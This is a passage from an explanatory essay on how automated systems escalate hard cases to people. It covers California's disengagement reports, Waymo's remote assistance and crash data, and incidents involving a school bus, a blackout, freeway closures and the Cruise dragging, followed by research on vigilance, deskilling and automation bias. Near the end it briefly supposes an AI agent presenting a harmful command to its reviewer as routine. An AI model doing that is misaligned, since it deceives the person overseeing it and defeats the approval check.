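The Robot Report pointed out that, within these rules, each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called the statistic "messy" because teams reported different things.

Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, a single number that anyone could rank. This score became popular partly because nothing better was available. Claims Journal (2020) described the DMV's figures as the only standardised measure of the technology that the American public could see.

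Waymo (2019) announced that its cars had driven 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, about twice as far as the year before. In a statement quoted in Techwire's *Autopilot vehicle safety improving but hiccups remain*, Waymo took this as a sign that its cars were getting better at situations a human driver might see once in a lifetime or never. Two years later its figure had risen to 29,945 miles, the best in California, but by then Waymo had changed its mind about the measure. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) quotes the company as writing that a year's rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance".

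| Company | Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2018 | about 1.26 million | 114 | 11,017 |
| Waymo | 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Cruise | 2020 | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| AutoX | 2020 | 40,734 | 2 | 20,367 |
| Toyota | 2020 | 2,875 | 1,215 | 2.4 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
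| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The last yearly report covers December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog still compared them in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, writing that Nuro's cars had been unable to drive 700 miles before a person took over. But 700 miles was the average distance between disengagements, not the maximum. If Nuro's disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches between them were longer than that.

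### Why the score is a poor measure of harm

A good safety driver takes over before anything goes wrong, so many disengagements are precautions. A company could report fewer disengagements by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous.

The score also depends on where the cars drive and what the company is testing. A mile on an empty suburban road counts as much as a mile through a city centre in the rain. Waymo's cars got about a third worse by this measure between 2020 and 2025, while the company built up a driverless service that now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. This is probably because the statistics exclude the commercial service, which uses the most mature cars, but include safety drivers' work with new vehicles and in new places. In July 2026, for example, Waymo announced that it had begun testing a new Hyundai model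 with a specialist on board.

Some of the rankings are based on very few disengagements. AutoX came third in 2020 with two, which is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 5,600 to 168,000 miles between disengagements.

The most serious gap in disengagement records is that they omit errors nobody noticed. Suppose car A disengages every 5,000 miles and makes a mistake that neither the software nor the driver notices every million miles. Car B disengages every 20,000 miles but makes such a mistake every 100,000 miles. Car B's disengagement record looks four times as good, although it makes ten times as many unnoticed mistakes per mile.

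The DMV's 2020 figures were the first to show who or what ended the self-driving each time, which helps in interpreting the records. If the software ended it, the software had detected a problem. If the driver did, the software may have been about to make a mistake without detecting it. Once the company removes the driver, some of those driver takeovers become cases where the software fails and nobody steps in, while others turn out to have been unnecessary. Miles per disengagement counts all of these disengagements equally.

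The score still contains some information. Differences in routes or caution can hardly explain why Toyota's test cars averaged 2.4 miles per disengagement and Waymo's nearly 30,000. But the score did little to distinguish the leaders. Cruise's was within 5% of Waymo's in 2020, and Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026).

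### California's replacement

In April 2026 California adopted rules that abolish disengagement reports. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. The department accepted companies' argument that safety drivers often switch off the system for routine or discretionary reasons, and that disengagements are therefore less closely linked to safety than the alternative measures.

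The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) names three new safety metrics:

- **System failures.** These are malfunctions or degradations that prevent the software from driving reliably. In tests with a safety driver, the company reports a failure if the driver takes over because of it, and describes the cause in plain language.
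- **Immobilisations.** These concern only driverless cars, and include stops in a minimal risk condition.
- **Hard braking.** The company reports when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This applies on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

Companies now send test reports on all three every month, and they had 120 days after the rules took effect to start. The DMV also collects mileage, crash reports and the notices that police officers issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

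Hard braking is less open to interpretation than a disengagement, because a car's braking either passes a set threshold or doesn't. Counting immobilisations is also an improvement, because a stuck car can do harm before help arrives.

The definition of a system failure is more questionable. Suppose a test driver takes over because the software, with every component working normally, is about to steer between cones into a closed lane. A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out of its report, even though the car would have entered the lane without the driver. The companies were right that many takeovers are only precautions, but the new rule may also exclude some that prevented a crash.

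### How often do driverless cars ask for help?

A driverless car has no safety driver, so its closest equivalent to a disengagement is a request for remote assistance. California's new metrics don't include the number of miles per request, which would show how often the software detects that it needs help.

In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars request human help. The office reported that all seven companies refused to answer. It argues that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims that their cars drive themselves.

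The companies were more open about connection delays, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's is about 150 milliseconds for workers in the US and 250 for those abroad, who make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A delay of 250 milliseconds probably matters little to a stationary car that has to wait several seconds for a person's answer, but it would matter more to a moving car or one that a person was steering remotely.

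All seven companies also told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this, because the Waymo car in Austin acted on a wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus.

Waymo has published enough for a rough estimate of its request rate. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* notes that the company had kept such numbers confidential until February 2026. Besides its staffing of about 70 people for 3,000 cars, Waymo disclosed that month that the fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so

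4,000,000 / (168 × 70) ≈ 340 miles per staff-hour

Even if every worker were busy every minute, this would allow less than 11 seconds of human attention per mile. A person driving at 20 miles per hour spends three minutes on each mile. So the software must be doing nearly all of the driving, however often it sends workers requests for advice.

To get from there to a request rate, one needs to know how long a request takes and how busy the staff are, and Waymo has published neither. If a request took one minute and staff were busy half the time, each worker would handle 30 an hour, and the cars would make one request per 11 miles. Both assumptions are purely illustrative, and other assumptions give very different results:

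| Time per request | Share of time staff are busy | Requests per staff-hour | Miles per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 60 | 6 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 30 | 11 |
| 1 minute | 10% | 6 | 57 |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 1.2 | 280 |

Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about one per 10 miles driven. One request per 11 miles would mean nearly one per ride, and one per 280 miles would mean one every 28 rides. The true distance between requests could be well above 11 miles, because Waymo needs spare staff for busy periods and because the 70 staff include a team that handles collisions and emergency services. It could also be shorter than 11 miles if most answers take only a few seconds.

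The exact rate would still be hard to interpret. A car may seldom request help because it drives well or because it fails to recognize when it needs help.

### Waymo's crash rate

Crash data have the advantage of including crashes that the software did not predict. On its safety page, Waymo compares the crashes of its driverless cars with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

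| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, NHTSA. For human drivers it uses police reports and mileage data from the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, based on an estimate that 32% of them go unreported. The other two rows have no such adjustment and show reductions at least as large, so the adjustment can't explain the result.

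Teoh and colleagues, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion by another method. They read the federal reports on 736 crashes of highly automated cars from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes. Nobody can calculate comparable rates for the other fleets, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

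The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that 45% of Waymo's crashes involved cars with no passengers (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). An empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated this effect across several companies. People were hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because the objection weakens the injury figures but doesn't affect the airbag figures.

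The campaigners also call Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year. This doesn't matter much for common crashes, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo would have had at the human rate, and that number is large. But they have a point about deaths. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 4,900 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect only about six involvements in Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The comparison is therefore strong evidence about average harm, but it provides little evidence about the rarest and worst events.

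Teoh and colleagues add that a fleet can crash less often than people and still not be "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Another limit, according to Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

### How much credit does escalation deserve?

Waymo describes remote assistance as "part of the reason Waymo has been able to scale its operations safely". The crash comparison can't measure how large a part, because it compares human drivers with the whole service, including the sensors, the software, the remote staff and Waymo's choice of roads. Isolating the effect of escalation would require comparing Waymo's cars with identical cars that had no remote assistance.

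The kinds of crashes that Waymo's cars avoid suggest that their safety comes mostly from the software. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. Such crashes usually develop too fast for a remote worker to prevent, because the worker needs seconds to answer and can't apply the brakes.

Escalation may still prevent crashes indirectly. If a car can refer an odd pattern of cones to a human, its designers can program it to stop when uncertain without leaving it stranded. But stopping also creates risks. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a car that has stopped in the road, but not delays to emergency vehicles, such as the two minutes for which a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026.

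The federal crash reports don't help separate these effects. They have a field for operator type, but Jang found that Waymo entered "none" for its driverless cars while Cruise entered "remote", even though Waymo's cars can also contact remote staff. Teoh and colleagues want the reports to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance.

Crash records would be more useful still if they showed whether the car had requested help before the crash, how long it waited and what answer it received. Researchers could then count a crash that the car caused without requesting help as a missed case, and a crash that followed wrong advice as the remote worker's error. If they also had the total number of requests, which the companies refused to give Markey's office, they could begin to estimate how often real cars detect a hard case and how often people answer correctly.

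## What has gone wrong when driverless cars met cases they could not handle?

The best evidence of how escalation fails comes from individual incidents that became public. These are a biased sample, because nobody publishes a report when a remote worker gives a good answer and the car drives on. The incidents show where escalation can fail and how much damage followed, but not how often it fails.

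### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

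The NTSB's preliminary account of March 2026 describes a Waymo car that asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus while the car waited for an answer. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. One more vehicle followed. There was no crash. The agency had not yet determined the probable cause when it published the account.

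Most of the handoff to a human worked. The software detected a possible school bus, the car stopped in a safe place, and the question reached a person. But the car would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave, so in this case the request for help made the outcome worse.

The worker may have misread the picture or answered carelessly, but this is unclear from the NTSB's account. Markey's office wonders whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither looks like a good explanation. Only Waymo's workers abroad may work without a US licence, and a typical delay of a fraction of a second couldn't hide stop arms that stayed out throughout the exchange.

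A car's ability to reject bad advice should help when the advice conflicts with what its software has already established, as when a proposed path runs into a parked truck. It helps much less when the car requests advice because its software can't work out the answer, since it then has little basis for overruling the reply. A company could require a second worker to confirm any answer that would send a car past a possible school bus, but this would mean longer waits.

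Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the Waymo car did no worse than most of the traffic. But unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in a fleet's software or procedures can turn up wherever the fleet drives. Austin's school district has reported that Waymo cars have passed its buses several times since the start of the school year, including a bus on a special-needs route two days after this incident.

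The federal regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an inquiry in October 2025, after a Waymo car came out of a side street and turned across the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the software or a worker decides that a car may proceed. A week later, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. The January incident happened a month after that. A person made the decisive mistake, and better software for recognising buses can prevent such a mistake only if the car no longer needs to ask a person.

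### A blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the intersection for a reply.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals had failed as early as noon and that its cars had coped for several hours without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Cars stood at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

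An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can build up. Suppose cars send 100 requests a minute and the staff can answer 70. The backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait

900 / 70 ≈ 13 minutes

The staff have worked at full speed the whole time. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour. If the staff could handle 90 requests a minute instead of 70, only 300 would be waiting after the first half hour, and the wait would be a little over 3 minutes. In a real fleet, the queue stops growing once most of the cars are in it, because a waiting car sends no new requests.

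Poor management of the queue of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to go while another Waymo is blocking it, so somebody has to work out which car to free first. Smith suspects this is difficult for companies whose systems treat each car as independent.

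In a filing on the blackout, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Reports often give the wrong number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it, which SFCTA says happened at least 63 times.

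Successes are rarely counted, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there was fewer than one long stop for every four signals crossed.

A few cars caused most of the serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA doesn't report how the delay affected the patient.

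The people who needed the cars moved also struggled to reach Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city called that hotline 31 times, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly. A California law now requires companies to connect callers from emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

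It is hard to say what the confirmation requests prevented, though they may have stopped a few cars from driving out in front of cross traffic. Waymo says its cars can recognise a dead signal in most contexts, and that it introduced the checks out of caution when the service was young. If so, most of the requests that evening were unnecessary. An unnecessary request does almost no damage when one car sends it on a normal night and gets an answer in seconds, but when hundreds of cars send requests at once, the streets can fill with stationary cars. Waymo has since made its cars send requests less often during a regional power cut.

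Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the blackout an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo explained that its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back were too optimistic. Both may be fair, but the delay shows that somebody must watch the whole fleet as well as answer individual cars. Each worker saw a single car at a dark signal, which looked harmless, but the danger came from the number of such cars.

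The harm in December was modest partly because the emergency was a power cut. In an earthquake, which Koopman also asked about, more people would need ambulances, and the mobile network might fail along with the traffic lights.

### Closed freeway lanes

The cars in Austin and San Francisco did request help. During 2026, Waymo's cars also drove repeatedly into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, and there is no published evidence that any of them requested help first.

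| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall |
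| June 16 to 29 | No new events reported | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on June 25 |
| November | Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 | California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11 |

According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the software in the earlier events failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second kind of failure, the software may well have detected the cones and still rated driving between them as the best option. A car whose software rates its plan highly might never set off a trigger based on low confidence.

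Neither the filing nor the California DMV's explanation for its ban in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) mentions whether any of the cars contacted remote staff. If none did, all of these were missed cases and escalation prevented nothing. Any car that did contact staff got an answer that was late or wrong, because it still ended up in the closed lanes.

The remedy suggests that Waymo saw the problem mainly as one of recognition. The new software is better at recognising construction zones and slows the car when it may be in one. The extra remote assistance can help cars get out of a zone but doesn't keep them from entering. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures, like those in Phoenix, beforehand. This measure relies less on the car's own detection, because people give the cars this information and the cars don't have to discover the closure and request help.

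These measures were not enough, as a DMV spokesperson pointed out to KQED that the November incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrections. The update may have been incomplete, or the new closures may have differed from those the engineers had studied. If the closures differed, Waymo would face the problem Koopman illustrated with an imaginary car that meets 100,000 kinds of surprises, so fixing any one kind removes very little of the risk.

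Waymo told Newsweek that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The lack of harm so far is weak evidence about how bad such an error could be. The DMV based its ban on repeated entries into active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", and a car that drove into a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. Seven cars made the mistake on a single day in May, so the risk of a bad outcome grew quickly.

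A ban on freeway driving finally stopped the incursions in California, and it works whether or not a car recognises a closure. It will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, and the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California. However, the cars now also miss every freeway trip they would have driven without trouble.

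### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

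Cruise (2024) made public two investigations that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from them:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 miles per hour, and its software registers a collision at the side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
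| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel slipping and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was injured but survived, Carrier Management (2024) reports.

The pull-over was a safety feature. Cruise had programmed several responses to a collision, depending on where the software placed the impact. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop. After a less serious collision, it should have moved to the outermost lane and stopped there. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car and chose to pull over. The car was already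 in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The system followed a reasonable procedure based on an incorrect model of its surroundings. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have realised some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

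Remote staff had sound and pictures within five seconds, and one of them later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing bumps. But the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving off, too short a time for anyone to assess the crash. If it had waited even ten seconds, the staff would probably have seen enough to keep it there. Koopman recommends such a brief wait after any detected collision. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have preferred the car to move quickly because the city had criticised its cars so heavily for blocking traffic.

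It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman, using Exponent's figures, argues that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Remote assistance could not have prevented the collision.

A slipping wheel kept the woman's injuries from getting worse. Her legs were holding the wheel back, and the software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. An automatic check designed for mechanical trouble thus helped her more than the remote staff did. The staff became useful only afterwards, when rescuers used the car's communication system about eight minutes after the crash to ask them to keep the car still while they freed her.

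What the staff knew also went no further. Koopman finds no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander called them after two minutes. Cruise's incident team, working from the remote staff's report, classed the crash as a "minor collision" and took two hours to upgrade it. Managers first learned of the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer looked through the remote assistance data. People who receive an escalation may need to escalate it themselves, and Cruise handled that second step worse than the first.

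One person was severely injured, but other cars had the same flaw, and Cruise recalled 950. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, largely because officials believed it had not told them about the dragging.

### The limits of a safe stop

Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible risk, despite its name. The SAE standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for where and how a car may stop. He thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in SAE Level 3, the class of vehicles that still need a person ready to take over.

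The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the cars in the blackout should have got out of the way. A fixed rule to stop on the spot would have prevented the dragging but would leave cars in intersections, while a fixed rule to pull over would clear the intersections but could lead a car to drag someone. To choose well, the software has to detect whether somebody is under the car or an ambulance is behind it, and it may not be able to do that in a strange situation.

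Asking a person could settle the matter, and Koopman's brief wait after a collision would be a good rule on an ordinary night. But an earthquake could cause many small collisions just when the queue is longest or the connection is down. Each car would then either stand in the road for a long time or move before a person could check what it had hit. A company can reduce this risk by putting collisions at the head of the queue, and SFCTA reports that Waymo has introduced a form of triage for operational problems since the blackout. Triage works as long as staff can keep up with the urgent requests. When supervisors asked by what date Waymo would have the capacity to respond faster, its representatives declined to answer.

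## Do people judge escalated cases well, or just approve them?

The harm formula's *j* depends partly on how well people judge the cases that reach them. A remote worker gave a Waymo car in Austin the wrong answer to a plain question about a school bus, so getting a case to a person doesn't guarantee a good judgement.

People let bad cases through for at least three reasons. They may fail to notice a rare event, lack the skill to handle it, or approve whatever the machine proposes without looking. These problems need different remedies, since more training won't help someone who approves requests unread, and a pilot who is out of practice at flying by hand needs more than a clearer screen.

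### Noticing rare events

People who search for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

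*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which breast-screening specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is a problem for anyone watching for many kinds of rare danger, because each kind is much rarer than all of them combined.

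Some misses come from haste. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "nothing there" can get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly. In some experiments, people caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

Watching for brief signals is harder still. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report its rare double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in such vigilance experiments soon disappears, while a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A safety driver's job is more like watching the pointer than reading a scan, because signs of danger on the road can also be brief.

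On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it failed to predict her path. The driver had spent much of the trip looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

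In all these examples, people had to find the problem themselves, whereas an escalated case has already been flagged. A remote worker who gets a question about traffic cones knows that something is odd and roughly where to look. The low-prevalence effect and the research on vigilance are therefore stronger arguments against relying on safety drivers than against remote assistance.

The flag is less useful if the system escalates many harmless cases. In the earlier example of a million actions, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one request in 12 involved a hard case. If a coding agent asks permission for every command, perhaps one request in a thousand is dangerous, and the person who answers is again searching for something rare.

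### Losing the skill to step in

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators keep the hardest work but lose the routine practice that would have prepared them for it. The more reliable the machine, the less practice they get, so Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

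The crash of Air France Flight 447 on June 1, 2009 is the best-known case. The Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

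The pilots knew at once that something was wrong, so this was a flagged case. But the French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so they may never have acquired this skill, rather than lost it. The warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low to count as valid and started again when they lowered the nose, so the right action appeared to set it off. Other crews had kept control after similar failures.

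A study of doctors in Poland offers more systematic evidence. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

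Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was 25.3% in the 734 examinations done with the software, so it looks helpful if those are compared only with the later examinations done without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may also have come from doctors doing worse without the software.

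The study has serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- The comparison of before and after wasn't randomised, and the two groups of patients differed in age, sex and reasons for the examination.
- The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may simply have been busier.
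- Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean.
- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, they may have lost a habit of looking carefully, which they could probably regain faster than a skill. The evidence from other hospitals is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal".

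### Approving without looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97% of those events.

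The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people overlook what automation does not report and follow its advice when that advice is wrong. A person who answers escalated requests mainly risks following wrong advice, for example when an agent presents a harmful command as routine.

The strength of automation bias depends on who takes part in the experiment. Of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. People can also start to ignore a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to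 a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

Professionals can also defer to AI too readily. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes. They judged applicants' mathematical ability, which was known from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Randomly chosen recruiters received AI recommendations, whose quality also varied at random. According to the abstract published by Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. The recruiters with the better AI also spent less time on each resume and were more likely to select the AI's candidate automatically.

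Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people have less reason to try as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and an alert reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, leaving 4% of final answers wrong. If a better AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10% of the mistakes, 4.5% of final answers are wrong. Selective escalation should weaken this effect, because a reviewer who sees only doubtful cases has more mistakes to find and so more reason to look.

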